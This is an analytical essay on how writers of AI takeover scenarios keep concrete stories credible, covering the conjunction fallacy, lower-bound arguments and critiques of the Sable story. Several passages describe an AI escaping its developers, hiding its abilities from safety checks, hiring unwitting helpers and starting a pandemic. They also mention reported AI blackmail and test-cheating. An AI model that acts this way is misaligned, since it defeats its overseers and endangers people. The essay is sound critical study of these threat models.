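# How writers of AI scenarios try to keep a concrete story credible

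## Why a detailed story persuades more and is less likely to come true

An AI scenario is a concrete account of how events involving advanced artificial intelligence could unfold, usually with dates, actors and a fixed order. Many of the best-known scenarios describe a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The AI in these stories is usually misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. It is often also a superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

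Writers turn to scenarios because abstract warnings are hard to picture. Someone who argues that a misaligned superintelligence could take over will soon be asked how. Replying that a clever enough planner would find a way gives the listener nothing to imagine. A specific answer gives the listener a picture, but the author cannot know which servers the AI would use, whom it would pay or in what year, so any full answer is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Readers may then believe the story too readily because its parts fit together so well, or they may reject the whole argument because they know one detail is false.

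Vividness here means how easily a reader can picture what an author describes. Credibility means how much reason a careful reader has to believe what the author claims. It depends on what exactly is being claimed, because an author can tell a narrow story to support a broad claim. A writer whose fictional AI buys a shipping company in March may mean exactly that, or only that an AI with money could buy help. The broader claim deserves much more belief, but authors do not always make clear which one they intend.

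### The conjunction rule

The conflict between vividness and credibility has a simple mathematical core. The conjunction rule of probability theory is that two things happening together can never be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens, but A may also happen without B. A and B together are therefore never more likely than A alone, and they are equally likely only if B is certain to accompany A. This holds whether or not the events influence each other. Adding details that make one another likely lowers a story's probability by less, but never raises it.

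A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened (this is called a conditional probability). The probability of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%. The story becomes more likely false than true at the seventh step, even though a reader would be right to call each step very likely given the earlier ones.

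### What the experiments found

People do not judge stories this way. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported on dozens of problems they had given to more than 3,000 people. One of their experiments closely resembles reading a scenario. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended in the same year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

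The forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits figures of very different sizes) was 0.14% for the diplomatic break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. They gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one, even though the break happens in every future where both events happen.

Students also judged more detailed scenarios to be more likely. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked undergraduates in British Columbia how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The average estimate was 2.2%. Other students, asked about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same toll, gave an average of 3.1%. The gap was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which was rated at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise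 in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that mentioning the price rise made less difference because a large fall in consumption already brings one to mind.

Their explanation is that people make an easier judgement instead of estimating the probability. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, a former philosophy student with strong views on social justice, and asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second, apparently because they judged which option resembled Linda more closely. When the researchers left out the description and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost no one judged the feminist bank teller more probable.

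In forecasts, a causal link can make a combination of events seem more probable than one of the events alone, as resemblance does in the Linda problem. In one study, 58% of students without statistical training thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers split the two facts between two unrelated men, the share of errors fell to 29%. In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by probability. The finding that he had killed an employee ranked higher when it included the motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police, even though that motive excludes every killing for revenge or in self-defence. A well-made scenario consists largely of such causal links, since each event gives the reason for the next.

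Professional knowledge did little to prevent the error. Among doctoral students in decision science who ranked Linda's possible occupations in a longer list, 85% broke the rule. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better when they rated the two critical statements side by side, but 36% still went wrong. Readers of a scenario seldom have that advantage, because they see the detailed version without the bare outcome next to it.

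Other psychologists have disputed what these results show. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people reason better about counts than about probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman had seen errors on a version of the heart-attack question fall from 65% to 25% when they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage". Ralph Hertwig added that "and" is ambiguous, since "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group. He and Kahneman then ran joint experiments with a third psychologist as arbiter, and *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported that counts alone did not remove the effect. In the Linda problem, it disappeared when students read a clearer phrase ("bank tellers and are feminists") and judged that item alone, but returned when they had other items to compare. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity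 was only one factor, and Kahneman that some conditions override the intuition.

A later replication with 1,032 participants supported Kahneman somewhat more strongly. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, used no comparison items and still found the effect for Linda under both wordings. Participants estimated that roughly 19 women in 100 would fit the conjunction, against 10 who would be bank tellers. The study found no effect for a second character, a rebellious artists' son called James. The error is real, but it depends heavily on the content of the story.

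Ambiguous wording is a weak explanation for the Istanbul result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, pointed out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

Several of Yudkowsky's readers raised a different objection, which matters more for scenarios. A question that mentions an invasion of Poland may alert a forecaster to a route to a diplomatic break that had not occurred to him. If these readers are right, the forecasters with the shorter question were the ones who erred, because they failed to imagine that route and underrated the chance of a break. The two averages cannot both be sound, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. (In a related tendency, which psychologists call the unpacking effect, people give an event a higher total probability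 when someone lists its separate forms.) A detailed story can therefore give a reader good reason to raise his estimate of the outcome, but it cannot justify rating the story as more likely than the outcome.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit errors, and they warned that the results don't give an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. Their forecasting questions combined two events, while a published AI scenario may combine dozens, so we can only guess how much the effect grows with length.

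They thought a scenario can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible or help set bounds on a probability, but that it misleads when people use it as the main way to estimate one. Besides the conjunction error, they gave a second reason, which is that people judge a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, to be more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A reader of an AI scenario may therefore overrate the one route in the story and underrate the chance of reaching the same end by any route.

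### "Burdensome Details" and a reply to it

Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007) used these findings to warn about futurists. If extra detail makes a prediction feel more plausible but less probable, he reasoned, futurists may produce detailed histories of the future that are far more convincing than they deserve to be, and their audiences may accept a whole package of claims because a few in the middle are good. He described an acquaintance who admired the theory that universes reproduce through black holes made by advanced civilisations, and that universes have evolved to make civilisations do this. Yudkowsky replied that universes are more likely to reproduce for any reason at all than for that particular chain of reasons. Until then, he wrote, his acquaintance had taken the added details as support for the theory.

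His remedy is to ask of each part of a story, "How do we know this detail?" For example, he imagined a scenario in which a nanotechnology war begins when China refuses to join an arms control agreement, and he asked how the author could know that it would be China. He also proposed that readers add up the improbability of the parts. One way is to count in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If one claim has a one in two chance of being true (1 bit), and a second has a one in sixteen chance if the first is true (4 bits), the chance that both are true is one in thirty-two (5 bits).

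According to Yudkowsky, people who misjudge how likely a story is average the plausibility of its parts. That fits some cases, but probably not those with a strong causal link. An average can't exceed the plausibility of the most plausible part, but Tversky and Kahneman found judgements that did. They asked 96 students about a runner who might finish the second half of a mile in under 1:55 and might run the whole mile in under four minutes. Nearly half ranked the two together as more likely than either one alone. The causal link between two events seems to add plausibility of its own, so one weak detail may not put readers on their guard.

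Yudkowsky wrote that the Istanbul forecasters should have cut their estimate by "a factor of four, at least" when they met the word "and". The published averages differ by a factor of about 3.4, so a cut of that size would be the smallest that made the two answers consistent. A larger cut would be needed if diplomatic relations could also have ended without an invasion.

One reader of the essay replied that most people who write detailed futures mean only that something like them will happen. They add details because many listeners cannot follow an abstract warning, or attach quite different examples to it. A general statement about the dangers of reckless experiments has little effect on such listeners, but *Frankenstein* makes the danger clear to them, even though the novel has practically no chance of coming true as written. The reply is sound for illustrations, because an illustration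 is not a forecast and the conjunction rule limits only the probability of what an author asserts. But the same reader admitted that some people will mistake the fictional details for the substance of the claim.

Some writers on AI risk met that danger early on, when they told stories in which a superintelligence overpowers humanity using molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom. Yudkowsky's story is the best-known case. Sceptics attacked the technology and mostly did not address the underlying argument about the AI's goals and abilities. Their objection had some force against the story, but its force against the argument depends on whether a superintelligence could have overpowered humanity without such machines.

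### A small story with invented numbers

A short example helps to compare how authors have tried to deal with the problem. A company trains a misaligned AI, and the AI tries to take power. It copies itself to servers outside the company, earns money there and hires people who do not know whom they are working for. With their help it gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough power that no human opposition could stop it, and then keeps control. The probabilities below are invented for the arithmetic and are not anyone's estimates. Each assumes that every earlier step has happened. The last column gives them as counts, a format in which people made fewer mistakes on Tversky and Kahneman's health-survey problems.

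| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Futures remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tries to take power | 0.3 | 300 |
| It copies itself to outside servers | 0.6 | 180 |
| It earns money | 0.8 | 144 |
| It hires people who do not know whom they serve | 0.7 | about 101 |
| It gains a decisive advantage | 0.3 | about 30 |
| It holds on to control | 0.5 | about 15 |

The whole story has a probability of about 1.5%, but a reader who is already sure that the AI will make the attempt should give the rest about 5%, the product of the probabilities of the five later steps. The 1.5% figure is only as reliable as the six estimates multiplied to get it. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for cases where people multiply many badly judged probabilities and get a misleadingly low figure.

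The 1.5% is also the probability of this particular story, not of takeover in general. An AI might steal money it could not earn, or officials might hand over control that it would otherwise have to seize. The probability of takeover by any route is therefore at least 1.5%, and could be much higher.

Further detail widens the gap. Suppose the author adds that the AI makes its money by trading shares, which would be true in half of the futures that fit the story so far. The reader can now picture something definite, but the probability of the story has dropped to less than 0.8%, while the probability of takeover hasn't changed. If no AI could open a trading account, the new version would be false, while the plainer version would become less likely only to the extent that the AI couldn't make up the money in other ways.

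Writers have tried several ways to keep a story concrete while limiting how much the added detail counts against it. Some present the story as a lower bound on what an AI could do, or restrict the AI to means that already exist. Others write many short variants or give one story two endings. Still others put a probability on every step, label the story so readers know how to take it, or publish the models behind it so others can grade the result.

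An author who presents the example as a plain forecast is claiming that all six steps will happen in that order. Most devices for keeping a story credible are attempts to claim less.

If one detail is false, the plain forecast is false as told. For example, if the AI cannot hire anyone without revealing itself, then at least one of the six claims is wrong, and readers have to work out for themselves whether the AI could have managed without hired help.

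An author who commits to very little is hard to refute, but also tells readers less. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be worth more than a forecast of between 3% and 12%, although the wider forecast is more likely to prove right. In their view, a hypothesis has to risk refutation to be valuable, but it loses value when refutation is nearly certain. The plain six-step story is close to that point, and a device that protects it too well would push it towards risking too little to be valuable.

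Even if an author explains in a preface that every detail is only an illustration, readers may still argue about the details.

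## The story as a lower bound on what an AI could do

Writers can make the details of a story matter less by offering it as a minimum. They describe a plan by which an AI could take power, and claim that an AI far better at planning than they are would have at least as good a chance of success, whether or not it used that plan. Similarly, someone watching a chess master may notice a move that wins a rook. He can't tell what the master will play, but he can be fairly confident that it will be at least as good.

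### From one plan to a minimum

The argument starts from a plan that a human can describe. Let s be the chance that the plan would work if an AI carried it out. A better planner than the author could think of the same plan, or of another that is at least as likely to work. An AI that tries to take power will use the best plan it can find, so its chance of success is at least s:

P(takeover given that the AI tries) ≥ s

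This follows because the AI picks the plan with the highest chance of success out of all the plans it could find. The author's plan is one of these, so the plan the AI picks must be at least as likely to succeed.

In the small story from the previous section, the five steps after the AI decides to try to take power have a combined probability of about 5%. If that is the plan's chance of working when an AI attempts it, an AI that tries to take power has at least that chance of success.

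Suppose the plan in the story has a 5% chance of working, but the AI would choose it in only one attempt out of a hundred because it usually sees something better. The story as told would come true in about 0.05% of attempts. The AI's overall chance of success would still be at least 5%, because it passes over the plan only for one that is at least as likely to work. This lower bound therefore depends on whether an AI could carry out the plan, not on whether it would choose it.

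An added detail lowers the minimum if it makes the AI's plan less likely to work, but not if the AI might simply choose to do something else. In the earlier example, the AI made its money by trading shares in only half of the futures that fitted the story. If it simply preferred other ways of earning in the other half, the minimum stays at 5%. But if trading shares would succeed only half as often as earning money by any available means, a plan that required trading shares would work about 2.5% of the time, so the author would do better to leave that detail out.

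The argument depends on the plan really having the stated chance of success against people who notice and react. A sceptic who thinks the plan would work once in a thousand attempts can accept every step of the reasoning and still get a minimum of only 0.1%. The conjunction rule applies here too, because the plan works only if all its necessary steps succeed. A plan with twenty such steps will usually give a much lower minimum than a plan with five.

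The AI must also be able to find a plan as good as the author's and carry it out. Finding one may be easy, since an AI can read a published plan. Carrying it out is harder if the plan requires months and an open internet connection, but the AI has only an hour and a monitored channel. The AI must judge its options well too, because if it overrates a plan with a hidden flaw, it could do worse than the author's plan would have.

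Finally, the formula covers only an AI's ability to take power, so it gives no reason to think that one would try. A reader who thinks no AI would ever try should put the overall chance of takeover at zero, however good the plan is.

Relying on a disputed technology can make the minimum much lower. Suppose the plan in the small story has a 5% chance of working if a certain machine is physically possible, and no chance otherwise. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine is possible should lower the minimum from 5% to 0.5%. This doesn't change the AI's actual chance of success, which may be higher because the AI could have other plans.

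Authors may still have reason to include such a machine. If it would make success 90% likely, the same reader arrives at a minimum of 9%, better than the 5% from the plan without it. A reader who is certain that the machine can be built gets 90%, and one who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance gets less than 0.1%. A story that relies on a very powerful but very doubtful technology can therefore look overwhelming to some readers and worthless to others.

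Even a sound minimum of 5% doesn't show that doom is nearly certain, because the true figure could be 6% or 99%. For the overall chance of takeover to reach 95%, the chance that the AI tries and the chance that it succeeds if it tries must each be at least 95%, so an author who wants that conclusion needs a separate argument for each. But 5% may be enough for someone who only wants to show that the danger deserves expensive precautions.

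### Nanotechnology in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky used the device openly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) to kill everyone. In the second item, he claims a sufficiently capable system with even a moderate ability to influence the world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power and ending its dependence on human infrastructure. He then gives what he calls his "lower-bound model" of how it would kill everyone if it had no wish to avoid doing so.

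In the story, an AI with internet access gets outside people who don't know what the parts are for to make the first pieces of a molecular manufacturing system. That system builds others, the resulting machines copy themselves and spread around the world, and everyone dies at the same moment.

Yudkowsky explained that he usually chose nanotechnology because there was fairly detailed analysis of the minimum that molecular machines could do. He thought these physical minimums were enough to make his point. His story therefore contains two lower bounds. The first, about physics, is that molecular machines can do at least what the analysis describes. The second, about planning, is that a sufficiently powerful AI can do at least as well as someone who has read the analysis. In this version of the story, the second bound depends on the first.

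For a reader who accepts the physics, nanotechnology is an excellent choice. The AI needs little human help at the start and none later, and there is no long war in which people could recover, so s is high. This is probably why Yudkowsky could see the story as a modest claim while many sceptics thought it the wildest part of his case. The sceptics were multiplying s by a much lower probability that the machines could exist.

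Some critics doubted the science. One objected that a standard method for calculating how molecules behave omits the weak forces that the most efficient designs for such machines depend on almost entirely, so published calculations of how to build them could be wrong. Others doubted that an AI could act so quickly. *Contra EY*, which appeared a week after Yudkowsky's essay, questioned whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. A superintelligence might be able to design a machine from existing data, but if it has to learn from many failed experiments, it also needs laboratories, materials and time, which gives people more chances to notice.

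Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, which is to work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He remarked that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind AI system that predicts these shapes very well. The example shows that a confident judgement of what AI can't do may turn out to be wrong. It gives much weaker support to the rest of the plan, because predicting protein shapes is a long way from designing machines that build copies of themselves.

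He also pointed to AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This supports the premise that an AI need not stop at the human level. But AlphaZero could play as many games as it liked, and losing had almost no consequences. Yudkowsky accepts this contrast later in the list, where he writes that it would be too expensive to train an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. Such a system would have to apply what it had learned from problems that are less expensive to train on. The central dispute between him and the critics who ask about trial and error is whether it could do so well enough to succeed with few experiments.

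*One does not simply replace the humans* raises a further objection to the same item in Yudkowsky's list. It argues that the AI would be discovered before it could mass-produce replacements for the infrastructure that people run, such as power stations and chip factories. One reader answered that people might notice the machines early and still be unable to suppress them all, because they would spread too fast. That answer works only if the machines are about as capable as Yudkowsky supposes, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the technology.

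The third item of *AGI Ruin* lists several abilities that Yudkowsky would consider fatal, two of which don't involve nanotechnology. One is the ability to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter on hacked computers. The other is the ability to treat people as machinery to be manipulated, combined with any two-way contact with them. Both routes are less doubtful than the more vivid nanotechnology one, but Yudkowsky gives no worked-out plan for either. Readers therefore have little to picture, and a sceptic can't estimate s as he can for a definite story.

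The lower-bound story supports only a small part of the essay's argument. Yudkowsky was arguing that death was close to certain, and wrote that he would gladly accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He supports this conclusion mainly with other claims in the list. He argues, for example, that people must get an AI's goals right on the first try at which failure would be fatal, and that safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. The nanotechnology story is meant to show why such a failure would be fatal, but it gives no evidence that failure is likely.

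*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for a standard version of the argument with premises and a conclusion. It claims that people who expect ruin have mostly changed their estimates in light of many separate observations, rather than followed a single chain of deduction. The most important observations also differ from person to person. If so, refuting the nanotechnology story should lower their confidence only a little, and a newcomer who accepts the story has heard only a small part of the case.

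### The Sable story

Yudkowsky tells a much longer story with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. In the first part of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The second part is three chapters about a fictional AI called Sable.

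In the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set in the near future, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable with a new method that makes it perform better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic has it work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours, using 200,000 specialised AI chips. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much as Sable does in that run. Its thoughts gradually turn into a kind of language that Galvanic's safety checks fail to recognise. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but it holds back to avoid attention. Many of these details appear in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists what the group changed or left out when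 it retold the story in a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Sable then steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gathers money and human helpers, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. People give it more and more computing power, hoping to find cures. Sable becomes a full superintelligence only after that, and it then invents self-copying microscopic factories and covers the Earth with power plants. Nanotechnology comes much later than it does in *AGI Ruin*, after humans have lost most of their ability to resist. A reader who doubts the technology therefore has less reason to doubt the takeover, but may still reject the ending.

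Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls, which depend on details nobody can know in advance, and easy calls, which concern things that happen on almost every path the future might take. The order of future breakthroughs is a hard call, and in *Why did you pick this setup?*, one of their online notes to the book, they compare it to the exact weather a month from now. They regard humanity's fate after superintelligence arrives as an easy call.

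The distinction has a simple form in probability theory. The chance of an outcome is a sum over all the paths that might lead to it:

P(outcome) = P(path 1) × P(outcome given path 1) + P(path 2) × P(outcome given path 2) + …

Imagine a thousand equally likely paths, of which 950 end in extinction. Each path has a probability of only 0.1%, yet extinction has a probability of 95%. A storyteller who picks one of the 950 will almost certainly get the path wrong and will very probably get the ending right. (These numbers are invented, and they illustrate the claim without supporting it.)

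The claim that the outcome is an easy call is far stronger than a lower bound. One plan with a 5% chance of success is enough to set a minimum of 5%, but an easy call requires nearly every path to end the same way, including those on which governments intervene or the AI's first attempt fails. One story can't show that, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the problem. They write that ten stories or a hundred would have been more convincing, but that they had neither the time nor the space. In their view, the arguments in the first part of the book make the case, and the story helps readers see how those arguments fit together.

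*Resources for Part II* states that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that even a few choices, each plausible by itself, soon make a particular path very unlikely. The story often gives Sable several ways to reach its next aim and presents the choice among them as arbitrary. This suits a lower-bound story well. If Sable tries five ways of getting money and needs only one to work, a flaw in one of them does little damage to the plot.

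Many of Yudkowsky and Soares's other choices make things harder for Sable than they think reality would. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow version of events that readers could follow. They thought it quite plausible that Galvanic would simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, in which case the story could have skipped its middle chapter. They also made Galvanic a fairly careful company, which uses other AIs as supervisors and sets traps to catch misbehaviour. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they didn't want readers to think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. They expect the most reckless companies to do much less, and argue that those companies are the ones that matter, because one of them is enough to build the dangerous system.

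Handicaps like these make the lower bound believable. If an AI can win slowly against a careful company, it should be able to win quickly against a careless one. But this reasoning holds only if the story doesn't help the AI in other ways, and several reviewers thought it did.

The authors also say that they chose the plot partly because it was easy to write. A story set further in the future would have needed more invented technology, and each invention would have been another chance to be wrong. They expect the true future to be so strange that an accurate account would seem unbelievable, as a description of social media would have seemed to most people in 1925. They admit that their story is therefore more plausible than the real future will be, and so less realistic. This makes the story harder to assess, because readers can't tell from a plausible episode whether the authors think anything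 like it will happen.

In the short answers that accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the authors describe the story's ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". The ending is thus closer to a forecast than the events that lead to it, which makes sense because the authors consider the outcome easy to predict. The most exotic technology therefore appears in the part of the story that they mean most seriously.

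### What the reviewers said

One largely admiring reviewer, who had worked on the rival scenario *AI 2027*, disliked the Sable story. His main complaint was that the training method that makes Sable suddenly so capable seemed to be an extra assumption, invented to turn a world where many competing AIs improve over years into one where a single AI becomes dangerous almost overnight. He argued that if the authors think such a jump is likely, they should defend it at length, because it is their central disagreement with more moderate people, and that otherwise they had no need to include it. He also thought each dramatic twist gave readers another chance to decide that the story sounded crazy.

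The complaint matters to the lower-bound argument because, although Galvanic's caution makes Sable's task harder, the sudden jump makes it much easier. Nobody has time to study a slightly weaker Sable or build a rival to it. Another critic added that a real company would first try a version of the method that worked only a little, and that he expected other AI systems to play some part in events. If the plan's 5% chance of success applies only if the jump happens, and a reader gives the jump a 20% chance, the minimum falls to 1%, as it does with a doubtful technology.

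Yudkowsky and Soares reply that history does contain such jumps. They mention the atomic bomb, which most of the world first heard of when it destroyed Hiroshima, and ChatGPT, which became enormously popular in 2022, a year after experts had said that AI would not master human language soon. They also say they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly because they find that realistic. These are reasons to take a jump seriously, but the bomb and ChatGPT are examples of the public being surprised. People inside the Manhattan Project knew about the bomb before August 1945, and the question in the Sable story is whether the developers themselves would see the danger coming.

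A second defence is that the plot does not need the new method. In AI in Context's retelling, Sable is more like a larger version of today's language models, reasoning in words and running as many separate copies. Its makers wanted to show that a dangerous situation could arise without a major change in how AI works. This removes the technical objection, but a critic could still ask whether many ordinary copies would gain such a lead before anyone noticed.

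Kraus (2025) argued in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for the law and national security publication Lawfare, that intelligence is not the same as power and that an AI would not necessarily clear every obstacle as Sable does. He then listed defences based on those obstacles. Researchers could treat it as a warning sign if an AI starts thinking in a language they can't interpret, companies could better protect their systems from theft, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap language models could also check what a more powerful AI writes and remembers for signs of malice.

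In terms of the formula, Kraus argues that s is lower than the story suggests and that people can lower it further. Still, an AI blocked on one route would look for another, although a defence such as close monitoring could obstruct many routes at once. A plan also becomes less useful as a lower bound once people have read it and prepared, because the AI then needs a different plan that works equally well against the new defences.

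Kraus also objected that the world around Sable doesn't adapt to AI. He argued that by the time an AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, people will have lived through job losses, scams and other disturbances, and will probably have changed their laws and habits. Yet in the story there are no meaningful regulations, hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. A terrible plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic even for 2025.

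The authors had anticipated much of this. They ask whether the world would be better prepared if the story started later, and their short answer is "We can hope so." They accept that public alarm may grow, but Kraus says they give it little weight because they think humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. He thought a claim that broad would need a book of its own. He also suggested that other capable AIs might help people resist. The authors reply that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on the human side, so the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out.

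Kraus also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how careful Galvanic is. He writes that its team does no real safety testing, while they place it at the more paranoid end of the range. Both descriptions have some basis, because Galvanic tries to watch and restrain Sable during training but doesn't properly test what it can do before companies start to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why Galvanic is not careful enough in a separate note, and their short answer is that this is partly realistic. Whether the story counts as a lower bound depends a good deal on which kind of caution a reader expects from real companies.

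Kraus nevertheless thought it too early for sceptics to declare victory, and considered even a small chance of extinction arguably too high. A reader can therefore reject the book's near-certainty and still treat Sable as a lower-bound story, which gives a reason to put the chance of takeover above some modest figure.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and the Sable story where they should have given evidence. In the chapter on why AIs would develop alien goals, Barnett and his colleagues counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between imaginary creatures and more than 1,400 words about a hypothetical AI, but found practically no empirical research. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work, and they were answering people who think that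 work like theirs could destroy the world.

They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence, but they wanted a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it before a superintelligence exists. Without such predictions, they argued, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" and the book's method is closer to theology than to science. They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee today's language models and have since declared every new development compatible with their views.

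Part of this charge applies to lower-bound stories in general. If a critic shows that the AI in the small story could not hire anyone without revealing itself, the author may reply that the AI would find some other way. The author can repeat this reply each time a critic rules out another plan, and no one can refute it, because no human can check every plan that a superintelligence might find. But an author who replies this way has given up the original argument, which rested on the refutable claim that a particular plan had a particular chance of success. The author now claims only that some plan exists, and needs other reasons for believing it.

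Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reply with their argument about easy calls, that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. One earlier critic of MIRI called this a cop-out, arguing that a model of the world that justifies great confidence in doom should also yield new predictions about the years before it. The principle is sound. A doctor may know that an untreated disease is fatal without knowing which organ will fail first. But the doctor has seen many earlier patients, and there are no earlier superintelligences, so confidence in doom needs a different basis.

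Yudkowsky and Soares claim some evidence from existing systems. Their online material lists six kinds of behaviour, including Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail, a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. They write that these cases are just what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, and quite unlike what would happen if making AIs nice were easy. They give less weight to friendly behaviour because companies train chatbots to appear friendly whatever is going on inside.

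Barnett and colleagues answer that the bad behaviour on the list is recognisably human and rare. They add that millions of people use AIs every day and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, though they think the theory most naturally predicts such plotting. This seems to conflict with their charge that the theory can't be tested, since an observation can count against a theory only if the theory leads people to expect something different. The better version of their objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares accept the bad behaviour as evidence for their theory but discount the good behaviour as evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares may have a sound reason for this, since a deceptive AI and a friendly one could both act nicely. They would still have a stronger case if they had said beforehand which observations would change their minds.

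In an online discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where much of the argument was about whether money influenced either side, Yudkowsky pointed out that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. He did so in 2001, when he realised that AI might need work to make it safe, and again in the early 2020s, when he stopped expecting that technical work to be finished in time. This is evidence that his views can change, but both changes made him more worried, and critics can't learn from either what would make him less worried.

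Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who don't find Sable convincing to write their own equally detailed story about how everything turns out. They report that hopeful stories usually depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise is fair, because it makes optimists state their assumptions too. But the conjunction rule applies equally to hopeful and frightening stories. Finding a weak point in either kind shows only that one path, whether to safety or to ruin, is unlikely.

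## Telling the story with ordinary means instead of new technology

A writer who expects readers to doubt one part of a story can replace it with something they already accept. If the AI won by using molecular machines, the writer can ask whether money, hired help and existing kinds of weapons would have been enough. The aim is to keep the conclusion but explain each disputed step with the most believable sufficient mechanism, even if a more exotic one would work better.

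In the small story, the AI gains a decisive advantage with a probability of 0.3, given the earlier steps. Suppose the figure is that low because the AI relies on an invention the reader doubts, and the same reader would give 0.6 to a version with only familiar means. The probability of the whole story doubles, from about 1.5% to about 3%:

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

The story gains this much only if the author doesn't have to add a step to replace the technology. An AI with ordinary weapons might need thousands of copies of itself to cooperate in secret, for example, when one with self-copying machines might have needed no allies. If the reader gives that step a probability of 0.8, the story's probability is about 2.4%. At 0.5, it falls back to 1.5%.

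Readers who are sure that molecular machines are possible may think an AI is less likely to succeed with ordinary means. The story still loses little credibility with them, because they can reason that an AI able to win with ordinary means could also win with better ones.

### The case for dropping nanotechnology

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into the machines described in *AGI Ruin*. In the early 2000s, a small group of scientists set out to build factories that would assemble materials atom by atom, and hoped to have them on the market by 2030. In one of their simulations, a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five, although a later paper claimed it worked every time. The project's only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is extremely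 hard to image. Titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, such factories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all.

An AI might speed up the research, but titotal expected experiments to stay slow because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. titotal was estimating for roughly the next decade and assumed no sudden leap in AI abilities, so the estimate is less persuasive to readers who expect a superintelligence.

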